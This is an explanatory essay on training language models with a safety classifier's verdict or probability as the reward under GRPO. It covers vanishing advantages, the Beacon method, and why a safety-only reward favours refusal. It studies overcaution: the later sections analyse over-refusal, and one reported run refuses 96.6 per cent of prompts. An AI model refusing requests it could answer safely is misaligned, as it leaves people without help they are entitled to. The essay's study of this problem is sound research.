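# Using a safety classifier as the reward in training: what a binary safe/unsafe signal loses

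## How a safety classifier becomes a training reward

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a model that reads a prompt and an answer and judges whether the answer is safe. Companies widely use these classifiers as filters between a chatbot and its users to block harmful text. The classifier's verdict can also serve as a score during training. The developer has a language model write answers, runs the classifier on them, and adjusts the language model to make answers like those judged safe more likely. The simplest score is a binary reward, which is 1 for an answer the classifier judges safe and 0 for any other.

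A safe/unsafe label gives only one bit of information about a long answer. How much that matters depends on how the training procedure uses the resulting reward, so it helps to follow one training step.

### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore yield many different answers, and reinforcement learning relies on that variation. The model being trained is called the policy, and a rollout is an answer sampled from it for scoring.

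*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company trained its reasoning model of that name. Each training step starts with 32 prompts. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes 16 answers (rollouts) to each prompt, or 512 in total, and separate software assigns each answer a number, the reward. For a math problem, the software compares the final result with a reference solution and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A safety prompt has no reference solution, so a trained model scores the answer.

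DeepSeek-AI then updates the policy with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares the policy's answers to the same prompt with each other. An answer with a reward above the group's average has a positive advantage, and the update changes the policy's weights to make that answer more probable. Answers below the average become less probable. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update pushes the probability up or down. The policy never receives an example of a better answer, so it can learn what to do differently only from the rewards on its own attempts.

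Clipping is one of two mechanisms that keep the update from going too far. It removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set limit, relative to the policy that generated it. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restoring safety in reasoning models, sets this limit at 0.2 for its GRPO run. Once an answer being reinforced has become 20 per cent more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

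The other brake is the KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from drifting far from the model it started as. For a given output, GRPO estimates the drift as

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the output under the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model. The expression is zero when the two agree. If the policy makes the output twice as probable as the reference does, it comes to 0.19, and at ten times as probable it comes to 1.40. The objective subtracts this quantity after multiplying it by a coefficient, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.04 and DeepSeek-AI to only 0.001. DeepSeek-AI also replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so in its case the anchor moves along with the training and the penalty restrains drift only since the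 last replacement.

A safety classifier measures only one property of a text, so without the penalty, a policy could lose much of its knowledge or fluency and still receive full reward.

### From two probabilities to one number

Many safety classifiers are themselves language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential one. The classifier is the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned to read a list of forbidden categories together with a conversation. It first outputs a single token, either "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a second line. Because the verdict is one token, a developer can read the classifier's confidence from the token probabilities at that first position.

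Those two probabilities need not add up to 1, since the vocabulary holds thousands of other tokens and each of them takes some small share. Lee and colleagues deal with this by normalising:

$$r = \frac{p(\text{safe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.72 to "safe", 0.08 to "unsafe" and the rest to other tokens. The reward is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90, which is the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is safe, with no threshold applied. Lee and colleagues used this probability reward to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with eight rollouts per prompt and a separate 0/1 reward for correctly formatted reasoning. They compared this run with their own method, ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes on a fixed set of answers without reinforcement learning.

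Turning the classifier's probability into a binary reward also requires a threshold, which developers often don't write down. A developer who takes the more probable of the two words, "safe" or "unsafe", has in effect set the threshold at 0.5, so probabilities of 0.90 and 0.51 both become 1, while 0.49 becomes 0.

Reducing the classifier's output to a safe/unsafe label is optional, and seems to be a habit carried over from filtering. *ProbGuard* (2026), a proposal for estimating risk while a model is still writing, describes existing guardrails as typically mapping a text to a discrete label. That makes sense for a filter, which has to either show the answer or block it, but GRPO accepts any number as a reward. In the ThinkSafe paper, Lee and colleagues use a probability as the reward in the GRPO run and a pass-or-discard filter to select answers for fine-tuning.

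### Binary labels, binary rewards, binary policies

People use "binary" to describe the classifier's training labels, the reward and the policy's behaviour, but a criticism of one often doesn't apply to the others.

For Llama Guard, an in-house team of testers labelled prompts and responses as safe or unsafe in a dataset of 13,997 examples. A classifier trained on binary labels like these can still supply a continuous reward, as in the formula above, because it can output intermediate probabilities. If similar answers were sometimes labelled safe and sometimes unsafe, the classifier will tend to give answers of that sort an intermediate probability. These probabilities may not be calibrated, meaning they may not match the real frequencies.

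A classifier with more than two labels can also be turned into a binary reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier that labels content "safe", "unsafe", or "controversial", the last for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply. In one of the report's training experiments, the policy earns 1.0 only if the classifier labels both its reasoning and its final answer "safe". A controversial answer earns 0.0, the same as an unsafe one, so the reward loses the classifier's distinction between them.

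A binary policy, as distinct from a binary reward, sorts prompts into those the model answers and those it refuses. ThinkSafe's training data follow this pattern. Lee and colleagues prepend an instruction to refuse to prompts from a list of harmful ones, and sample ordinary answers for benign prompts. But responses can also fall between these two, and in one of their tests, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, sorted them into full refusal, partial refusal and full compliance. A binary reward does not by itself require a binary policy, because a careful partial answer earns 1 just as a refusal does. If training still produces a model that refuses wholesale, the reason must be how easily the policy can reach each kind of answer and what else the reward measures.

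### A deployed example, and why developers like the method

DeepSeek-R1 is a large released model trained with this method. DeepSeek-AI assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines, and used them to train a safety reward model point-wise, meaning on one answer at a time. The company trained its helpfulness reward model, which scores how useful an answer is, on pairs of answers. During reinforcement learning, the safety model evaluates the entire response, including the reasoning before the final answer, because harmful content can appear there too. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer.

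Each general prompt in this stage belongs to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and its answers receive that set's score. The reward on a safety prompt therefore doesn't measure how useful the answer was.

The labels are binary, but the reward appears to be continuous, because the paper describes it simply as the reward model's output and mentions no threshold. In an appendix, both reward models are described as trained on "ranked responses", which fits poorly with the safe/unsafe labels and point-wise training described in the main text. The main text is more specific, so it is probably the better guide.

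Classifiers appeal to developers mostly because they reduce labelling. At 512 answers per step, 400 steps produce 204,800 answers, and each needs a score before the next update. People could not read them that quickly. A classifier needs labelled data only once, in advance, and can then score as many answers as the developer samples. DeepSeek-AI argues more generally that supervised fine-tuning needs a written target for every input, while reinforcement learning can run on a smaller set of human evaluations or on a trained reward model. The company gives no cost figures for the safety part.

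A frozen classifier also gives the same text the same score at step 1 and at step 400, which a changing group of human raters would not. Running it takes little compute, since the score requires one pass over the text and no long written output. Training one need not take much compute either. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard in 500 steps on a single machine with eight GPUs.

Scoring a response takes little compute, but the training around it takes much more, because the policy has to generate new rollouts at every step. Lee and colleagues report 21.3 hours for their GRPO run, against about 3 hours for ThinkSafe with data generation included. Deng and colleagues measured a different online method, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranks newly sampled answers, and put its computation at 688 times that of supervised fine-tuning on the same model. They attribute the difference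 to the repeated sampling. For a developer who wants to save money on this kind of training, the rollouts are the first place to look. Replacing the classifier's probability with a 0 or a 1 saves essentially nothing, because the classifier has already run by the time the threshold is applied.

### Four answers to one question

An invented example shows what the threshold removes. A user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day, and the policy writes four rollouts. The probabilities below are also invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

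| Answer | Probability of "safe" | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal: the model cannot discuss medicines | 0.99 | 1 |
| General advice: follow the packet, do not combine products with the same ingredient, ask a pharmacist about other medicines | 0.93 | 1 |
| Slightly too detailed: the advice above, plus remarks on when doctors prescribe more, with no warning against trying it alone | 0.45 | 0 |
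| Dangerous: the packet limit is overcautious and the user can ignore it | 0.02 | 0 |

The refusal and the general advice both earn 1, so the update reinforces them equally, although only the general advice gives the user an answer. The two answers at the bottom of the table both earn 0, so the update discourages them equally. Yet most of the detailed answer is worth keeping and it needs only one more sentence of warning, while the dangerous answer could put someone in hospital.

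The threshold also exaggerates the difference between the general advice and the detailed answer, which share most of their content but receive the highest and lowest rewards. If the classifier had scored the detailed answer at 0.55, that answer would have received the full reward, as the refusal did.

Real model outputs vary in both of these ways. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a safety comparison of an OpenAI model with DeepSeek's, found that many of o3-mini's responses were so borderline that the evaluators struggled to classify them as safe or unsafe. A binary reward scores such responses 0 or 1 based on very small differences. DeepSeek-R1's unsafe responses were mostly easy to identify, but many contained excessive detail, which made them more severe. A binary reward gives all of these unsafe responses a 0, regardless of severity.

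Using the classifier's probabilities as the reward recovers some of the information that the threshold removed. The four probabilities average about 0.60. The detailed answer is 0.15 below that average and the dangerous one is 0.58 below, so the update suppresses the dangerous answer much more strongly. The probability reward helps less at the top of the table, where it ranks the bare refusal above the useful advice because the classifier estimates only safety and a refusal is about as safe as text can be.

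Researchers call a reward graded when it has more than two values and is meant to reflect how safe or harmful an answer is. A probability reward fits that description only loosely, because it measures the classifier's confidence. The 0.45 reflects the classifier's uncertainty about the detailed answer and doesn't measure how much harm the answer would do if it did break the rules. A trivial violation that the classifier flags with near certainty would score 0.02, the same as the answer that tells the user to ignore the packet.

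## Why identical verdicts leave nothing to learn from

If the policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO computes the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the classifier passes all eight answers in a group. Every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is 0. If the classifier rejects all eight, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is again 0. GRPO therefore treats a prompt that the policy always handles safely exactly like one on which it always does harm. The developer has paid for eight answers and eight verdicts in both cases.

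The policy's answers to that prompt can still change when the advantage is zero. All prompts share the same weights, so an update from a different prompt can make these answers better or worse. But the group itself contributes nothing that favours safe answers.

### How often the verdicts disagree

Under a binary reward, a group carries a signal only if it contains at least one safe and one unsafe answer. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy answers a given prompt safely, and assume that it samples its answers independently. All $G$ answers are then safe with probability $p^G$ and all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$, which leaves

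$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

for a mixed group. With eight answers this comes to about 99 per cent at $p = 0.5$, 34 per cent at $p = 0.95$ and 8 per cent at $p = 0.99$. The formula is symmetric, so $p = 0.01$ also gives 8 per cent.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and treats the two ends differently. Near $p = 1$, the signal fades because the policy has little left to correct. It also fades near $p = 0$, even though nearly every answer needs correcting. The lost signal near $p = 1$ can still be a problem, because a model with $p = 0.99$ gives a harmful answer about once in a hundred attempts, and a determined user can try that many times.

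Larger groups help only a little. At $p = 0.99$, going from eight answers per prompt to sixteen raises the chance of a mixed group from 8 to 15 per cent, but each group also needs twice as many answers. A thousand sampled answers therefore yield between nine and ten mixed groups on average with either group size.

The average safety rate of a training set is also a poor guide to how many groups will contain both safe and unsafe answers. If the policy answers half of the prompts safely every time and the other half unsafely every time, its average is 50 per cent, but no group is mixed.

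### What a mixed group teaches

In a group with one safe and seven unsafe answers, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the safe answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each unsafe one about −0.38. In an evenly split group, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare safe answer, which is useful on a prompt where the policy seldom produces one. But it gives the same extra weight to a classifier error, so if the one answer that passed is harmful, GRPO reinforces it with an advantage of +2.65.

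All seven unsafe answers get the same advantage of −0.38, however mild or severe they are, so a mixed group only provides information about which side of the threshold each answer falls on.

### When every answer is unsafe

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with plain GRPO on harmful prompts, using a binary safety reward and groups of eight answers per prompt. In half of the groups, all eight answers were unsafe. If every prompt had the same probability $p$ of a safe answer, $p$ would be about 8 per cent. More likely, the models almost never answered some prompts safely and did better on others.

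On the hardest prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high during training while the unsafe answers grew more varied. The measure of variety was semantic entropy, which is higher when sampled answers differ more in meaning.

The explanation that Chen and colleagues give depends on an entropy bonus, a term some developers add to the objective to reward the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. When all advantages in a group are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty still act on it. Suppose that every answer within the policy's reach is unsafe. The policy that maximises the two remaining terms is then

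$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights of the KL penalty and the bonus. Both were 1.0 in these experiments, so $\alpha$ is one half and the optimum is proportional to the square root of the reference probability. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent would move to 75 and 25. The policy becomes more inventive and no safer.

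Without the bonus, $\alpha$ equals 1 and the optimum is the reference model. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the version of GRPO described in the previous section, which has a KL penalty and no bonus. Chen and colleagues report no run without the bonus, so the growing variety fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it.

The assumption that the policy has no safe answer to sample also matters a great deal. If the policy gave one unsafe answer 99 per cent of the time and one safe answer 1 per cent of the time, the same formula would raise the safe answer's probability to about 9 per cent, and mixed groups would become common. An entropy bonus could then be part of the solution.

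### Beacon, and what its results can support

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Beacon. For each prompt, it pairs the answer with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest and so on, then drops the quarter of the pairs with the smallest gaps. This concentrates the update on the clearest contrasts, but it cannot create a contrast when all the answers get the same verdict. Beacon therefore adds a supervised term on harmful prompts, which raises the probability of a ready-made safe answer, including its reasoning. This gives the policy a target even if all eight of its own attempts failed. To protect ordinary requests, Beacon uses a reward that also counts usefulness and honesty on benign prompts, and a KL penalty towards the original model on those prompts only.

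The safe answers come from the training data of ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' method of fine-tuning a model on answers it generated itself. The figures below are error rates in per cent, averaged over four tests. An error is a harmful answer on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and a refusal of a safe request on XSTest.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
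| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 5.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 4.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 29.46 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 19.09 | 6.27 |

On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO raised the average error rate. The whole increase comes from StrongREJECT, where the error rate rose from 8.31 to 31.95 per cent, while errors fell on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and didn't change on XSTest. On the 8B model from the same family, GRPO lowered the StrongREJECT error rate from 4.47 to 2.24 per cent. I would not conclude much from a single jump, and GRPO improved the average on the other three models.

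It's also unclear which reward the GRPO column used. The preliminary study used binary rewards. For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues name ArmoRM, a reward model with continuous scores, but don't say whether plain GRPO received those scores or a 0/1 verdict. There is some evidence that at least some of the comparison runs used binary rewards. On Qwen3-8B, they count a wholly unsafe group as collapsed if no advantage in it exceeds 0.05 in size. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the largest advantage in a group at least about 1 unless the rewards are practically identical, which eight continuous scores rarely are. This isn't proof, because Beacon's reward also gives 0 to any answer with an invalid format, so eight badly formatted answers would tie too. The table therefore shows that plain GRPO left a lot of harm in place, but not how much of that harm a binary reward caused.

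Beacon's lead over GRPO is large and doesn't seem to depend on the evaluator. On Qwen3-8B, human annotators put Beacon's average error at 1.94 and GRPO's at 16.78, close to the automatic figures. The source of the lead is less clear. ThinkSafe reaches 4.50 on that model with supervised fine-tuning alone, which covers about four fifths of the distance between GRPO and Beacon. Yet when Chen and colleagues removed the supervised term from Beacon, the error rose only to 4.68, and removing the filter instead raised it to 5.42. I'd treat these component figures as rough, because one variant has a reported average error of 2.36 over four tests, but its XSTest error of 14.40 would alone contribute 3.60 to that average.

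Three methods that other researchers designed to counter vanishing advantages (NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO) scored between 16.09 and 16.54 on Qwen3-8B, slightly worse than plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that generic fixes are not enough for safety training. That may be right, but if these runs used continuous rewards, few advantages would have vanished, so the methods would have had little to fix.

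### One judge, two rewards

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind ThinkSafe) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the form of the reward. The judge was always Jev, a commercial safety classifier that returns a probability. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and two runs for each reward. They then counted the groups of answers to harmful prompts in which all eight rewards were equal.

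Thresholding the judge's probability at 0.5 left 92 per cent of these groups with no training signal. Using the probability itself as the reward reduced that share to 70 to 75 per cent. About 13 of the 32 prompts in each training step were harmful, so roughly one harmful prompt per step provided a signal under the binary reward, compared with three or four under the probability reward.

By the mixed-group formula, a 92 per cent share corresponds to $p = 0.99$ if all prompts are alike, but they probably weren't. Another classifier, used only for measurement, still labelled 12 to 20 per cent of answers in the binary runs unsafe. Some of that gap must come from disagreement between the two classifiers, and some probably comes from prompts on which the policy failed nearly every time.

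The judge's probabilities most likely tie so often because Llama frequently refuses with the same short sentence, and identical texts get identical scores. Rounding in the judge's output could add more ties. Neither kind of tie would be a serious loss, since eight copies of one refusal leave nothing to rank.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only 40 per cent of the groups had no signal when the reward was the probability from a newer version of Jev. A binary verdict from a different judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, left 85 to 86 per cent without signal. The gap is wider than on Llama, but Lee, Moon and colleagues didn't run Jev's own binary verdict on Qwen, so the change of judge could account for part of it. They also didn't test rewards with three or five levels, so it's unclear how much of the recovered signal a coarser scale would keep.

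### Small differences, large advantages

Having more groups with a signal helps only if the signal is meaningful. The advantage doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the classifier scores seven refusals in a group at 0.98 and the eighth at 0.99, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as the only safe answer among seven dangerous ones. The difference of 0.01 may come from a politer opening or a shorter sentence, but GRPO will still push the policy towards that refusal as strongly as it would towards the safe answer.

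The same problem has worse consequences when every answer in a group is unsafe. If seven dangerous answers score 0.02 and the eighth scores 0.03, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and is reinforced, although it is still dangerous. Chen and colleagues make this point about relative rewards in general, noting that an answer can be better than the others in its group and still be unsafe. Reinforcing the higher-scoring answer may move the policy from 0.03 to 0.3 and eventually to a safe answer, but only if the score differences reflect real differences in harm rather than noise. A binary reward would give all eight answers the same score and reinforce none of them.

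The measurements on Llama suggest that this magnification occurred. In the first 50 steps, the rewards in a group with a signal had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the binary reward and only 0.06 under the probability reward. Lee, Moon and colleagues normalise rewards within each group, which brings the advantages to the same typical size under both rewards, so a spread of 0.06 moves the policy about as strongly as a spread of 0.41. They describe the binary signals as sparse and oversized. The signals are sparse, but after normalisation they don't have an oversized effect on the policy.

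A developer can avoid the magnification by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, or by skipping groups whose spread is smaller than the classifier's noise. Leaving out the division also removes the extra weight on a rare safe answer. In the group with one safe and seven unsafe answers, the safe one would have an advantage of +0.875 instead of +2.65.

### What the reward loses and what the baseline loses

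When every answer in a group gets the same verdict, they all get the same reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which equals that shared value, so every answer's advantage is exactly zero. Removing the group baseline helps show how much the tied rewards and the subtraction each contribute.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse training with exact gradients, as if the developer could sample unlimited answers to each prompt. No group enters the calculation. What matters is the reward variance, meaning how widely the reward varies over the answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

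$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts at the start of training. A variance a thousand times smaller raises this lower bound tenfold. The reason is that the gradient shrinks with the variance, and its rate of change shrinks too, so the policy sits on a nearly flat surface and can't quickly leave it. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train the policy slowly if the scores lie close together. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found the same link between variance and speed.

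For a binary reward, the variance on a prompt is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier judges a response safe. The variance is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ or $0.01$, where the lower bound on training time is about three times higher than at $p = 0.5$. The variance depends on both the reward and the policy, and no choice of baseline can restore it.

The theorem doesn't automatically favour graded rewards, however. Grading adds variance when all the answers in a group fall on the same side of the threshold. When they fall on both sides, a binary reward can have more variance, because it turns scores of 0.45 and 0.55 into 0 and 1. For the Llama runs, squaring each reward's standard deviation and multiplying by the share of groups with a signal gives a rough average variance of about 0.013 for the binary reward and 0.001 for the probability reward. By that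 measure, the binary reward should have trained faster. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels most of this difference in scale. The probability reward's remaining advantage is that it gives a signal in more groups.

Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can produce high variance with one policy and low variance with another, which fits the gap between Llama and Qwen under Jev's probability. A developer therefore can't judge from the classifier alone whether it will give a useful training signal.

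Part of the signal lost when verdicts are identical is due to the baseline, because a different baseline can recover it from the same binary reward. Batch-wide normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation over the answers to all prompts in the batch. If 75 per cent of those answers are safe, every unsafe answer has an advantage of −1.73 and every safe one +0.58. A wholly unsafe group then produces a strong training signal against its answers.

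That push is of limited use because it lowers the probability of eight particular answers without specifying what should replace them, and most of the policy's other likely answers to such a prompt are unsafe too. If every answer the policy might write has the same reward, the exact gradient is zero under any baseline that doesn't depend on the individual answer, so the pushes cancel out on average over repeated sampling. Batch-wide normalisation also mixes the quality of an answer with the difficulty of its prompt, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt is reinforced because the prompt was easy.

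The older alternative is a learned value estimate, which the algorithm PPO uses. A second model predicts the reward for each prompt, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction. If the prediction for a hard prompt is 0.30, eight unsafe answers each have an advantage of −0.30. As the prediction improves and approaches 0.01, the advantage shrinks to −0.01. A uniform group therefore provides a signal only while the value model's prediction is wrong. The developer also has to train this second model. Chen and colleagues did not include PPO in their comparison.

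I think the group baseline gets somewhat too much blame. It turns a weak signal into an exact zero, but any method that learns only from the policy's own answers will struggle with a prompt if the policy almost never answers it safely.

### Dropping, resampling and adding answers

Since uniform groups have zero advantages, a developer can drop them from the update without losing any policy-gradient signal. This saves computation in the update and stops them from diluting the average over the batch. It doesn't save the computation already used to generate the answers, which is more than the update takes.

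Resampling goes further and draws new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. If 92 per cent of groups are uniform, as measured on Llama, each mixed group would take about 12 or 13 attempts, or 100 answers. A developer can also remove uniform prompts once before training, as the Qwen Team did in its experiment with Qwen3Guard, but the policy changes during training, so a prompt that was uniform at the start may become mixed later.

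All of these methods select prompts by how the policy already behaves on them. Dropping a prompt with eight safe answers loses little, but dropping one with eight unsafe answers removes a case where the policy most needs to improve. In an extreme example from ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt without any special instruction and kept the prompt for supervised fine-tuning only if all five were safe. If each answer has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, the prompt passes this filter 77 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent chance, it passes 3 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on the resulting data did not make Qwen3-8B safer, and its average error rose from 19.6 to 21.3 per cent.

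When the policy produces no safe answers to a prompt, it seems better to supply some. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, the safety classifier rejected only 0.16 per cent of its answers to harmful prompts. Without that instruction, the same model gave harmful answers to 35 per cent of the prompts in HarmBench and 38 per cent of those in WildJailbreak. The prompt sets differ, but the gap suggests that the model can write safe answers to many prompts on which it normally fails. Fine-tuning on the answers written under the instruction reduced the average error to 4.5 per cent, and Beacon's supervised term uses the same kind of answers inside GRPO. Adding these answers helps under both binary and graded rewards, so a study that adds them can't count the improvement as evidence for grading.

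A result on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B supports the same conclusion. GRPO with a continuous safety reward lowered that model's average error from 48.2 to 37.0 per cent, while ThinkSafe's fine-tuning lowered it to 29.7. In this one comparison, at one model size, a continuous reward did not by itself make up for the missing safe answers.

### One verdict for a long answer

Even in a mixed group, GRPO computes only one advantage per answer and applies it to every token in that answer. If a 400-token answer contains one harmful sentence of 30 tokens, the update suppresses all 400, including an accurate explanation and a sensible warning, because the reward doesn't indicate where the fault was. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

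Comparing answers within a group solves part of this problem. In the group with one safe and seven unsafe answers, the advantages add up to zero. If all eight answers are equally long and open with the same words, the updates to those words' probabilities cancel, leaving a net update where the safe answer and the unsafe ones diverge. Over many mixed groups, the policy can learn which passages affect the verdict. But with one informative harmful prompt per step, it has few such comparisons to learn from.

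The form of GRPO that Chen and colleagues use averages the objective over an answer's tokens, so each token of a long unsafe answer is discouraged more weakly than each token of a short one. An advantage of −0.38 comes to about −0.0019 per token in an answer of 200 tokens and −0.00019 in one of 2,000. Reasoning models write long answers, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens.

Replacing the verdict with a probability doesn't help here, since 0.45 is still one number for the whole text. Assigning credit to parts of the text requires more detailed scores, such as separate scores for the reasoning and the final answer, or risk estimates made while the text is still being written, as in ProbGuard. Training on a supervised safe answer also avoids the problem, because it gives the policy a target for every token.

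## Why a safety-only reward favours refusal

Even when a group of answers carries a signal, that signal can make the policy less helpful. A binary safety reward gives 1 to both a refusal and a useful safe answer, so a policy that refuses every request earns the same maximum reward as one that answers every request safely and well. Training tends to produce the refusing policy because refusing is much easier to do reliably.

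### A certain reward against an uncertain one

Suppose the policy refuses a prompt 10 per cent of the time, gives a useful safe answer 30 per cent of the time and a harmful answer the other 60 per cent. Suppose also that the classifier never makes a mistake. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the distribution that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

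The exponential multiplies the probability of every safe answer by the same factor, so refusals and useful answers keep their original ratio of one to three. If $\beta$ is small, harmful answers become very rare, and the policy refuses about 25 per cent of the time and helps about 75 per cent. In theory, this reward need not produce a model that refuses everything.

But training adjusts token probabilities in small steps rather than jumping straight to that optimum, and useful answers often begin with the same words as harmful ones. In this example the average reward is 0.4. A refusal gets 1, 0.6 above the average. Answers that start by complying get 1 only a third of the time, so their mean is 0.33, slightly below the average. The update therefore makes the opening words of a refusal more probable and those of a compliant answer less probable, even though a third of the compliant answers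 were what the developer wanted.

After each such step the policy attempts fewer answers, so it has fewer chances to learn what separates safe answers from harmful ones. When all eight responses in a group are refusals, every advantage is zero, and only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its original mix of responses.

A simple formula gives the point at which an attempt to help is worth the risk. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt turns out safe. Attempting beats refusing, in expected reward, when $q$ exceeds

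$$q^* = \frac{R_{\text{refuse}} - R_{\text{unsafe}}}{R_{\text{useful}} - R_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where each $R$ is the reward for that kind of answer. Under a binary reward this is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1. An attempt can at best tie with a refusal, and it ties only if the policy never slips.

This result holds even with a perfect classifier, because $q$ measures how often the policy itself produces something harmful. Real classifiers favour refusal somewhat more, because they seldom reject a refusal but do reject some harmless answers, which lowers the chance that an attempt earns the reward.

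Refusals are also easy to learn. One short sentence works for almost any prompt, while a useful answer has to be different each time, so learning to refuse one request helps the policy refuse others. When GRPO averages over an answer's tokens, each token in a short refusal also gets more weight than each token in a long explanation.

Replacing the binary verdict with the classifier's probability can make training favour refusal more strongly. For a group of four bare refusals and four pieces of general advice, scored as in the painkiller example, the binary reward gives all eight an advantage of zero, while the probability reward gives the refusals +1 and the advice −1.

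### What counts as over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely. Most developers want a model to refuse requests such as help with a bomb, so a high refusal rate on harmful prompts isn't a fault in itself. Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a widely used set of such prompts, also contains harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench is larger and has a difficult subset, OR-Bench-Hard.

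XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard can show very different refusal rates for the same model. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a one-sentence reminder about forbidden requests added to its instructions, without any training. The model's average score on five safety tests rose from 68.9 to 84.2 per cent. Its refusals rose only from 3.2 to 4.8 per cent on XSTest, but from 15.1 to 40.9 per cent on OR-Bench-Hard. A study that reports only XSTest could easily miss most of the increase in needless refusals.

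### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains the most direct test of a safety-only reward. The Qwen Team used GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, to train Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering ("thinking mode") or answer directly. Before training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt in the harmful categories of WildJailbreak, a public dataset. The team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

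This filtering concentrates training on prompts where the model sometimes gives a safe answer and sometimes a harmful one. On these prompts, refusing has a clear advantage over trying to answer. The training set contained no benign prompts.

The first reward was the binary one described earlier, which uses only the classifier and pays 1 if both the reasoning and the answer are "safe". The second, which the team calls the hybrid reward, adds a penalty for refusing and a score $h$ from WorldPM, a helpfulness reward model:

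$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team used two other graders to avoid measuring success with the same classifier that supplied the reward. The first, Qwen3-235B, is a much larger general model instructed to judge safety. The second, WildGuard, is a classifier from a different developer and also identified refusals. Arena-Hard, in the last column, tests general chat quality with GPT-4.1 as the judge. All figures are percentages.

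| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Direct | Classifier only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
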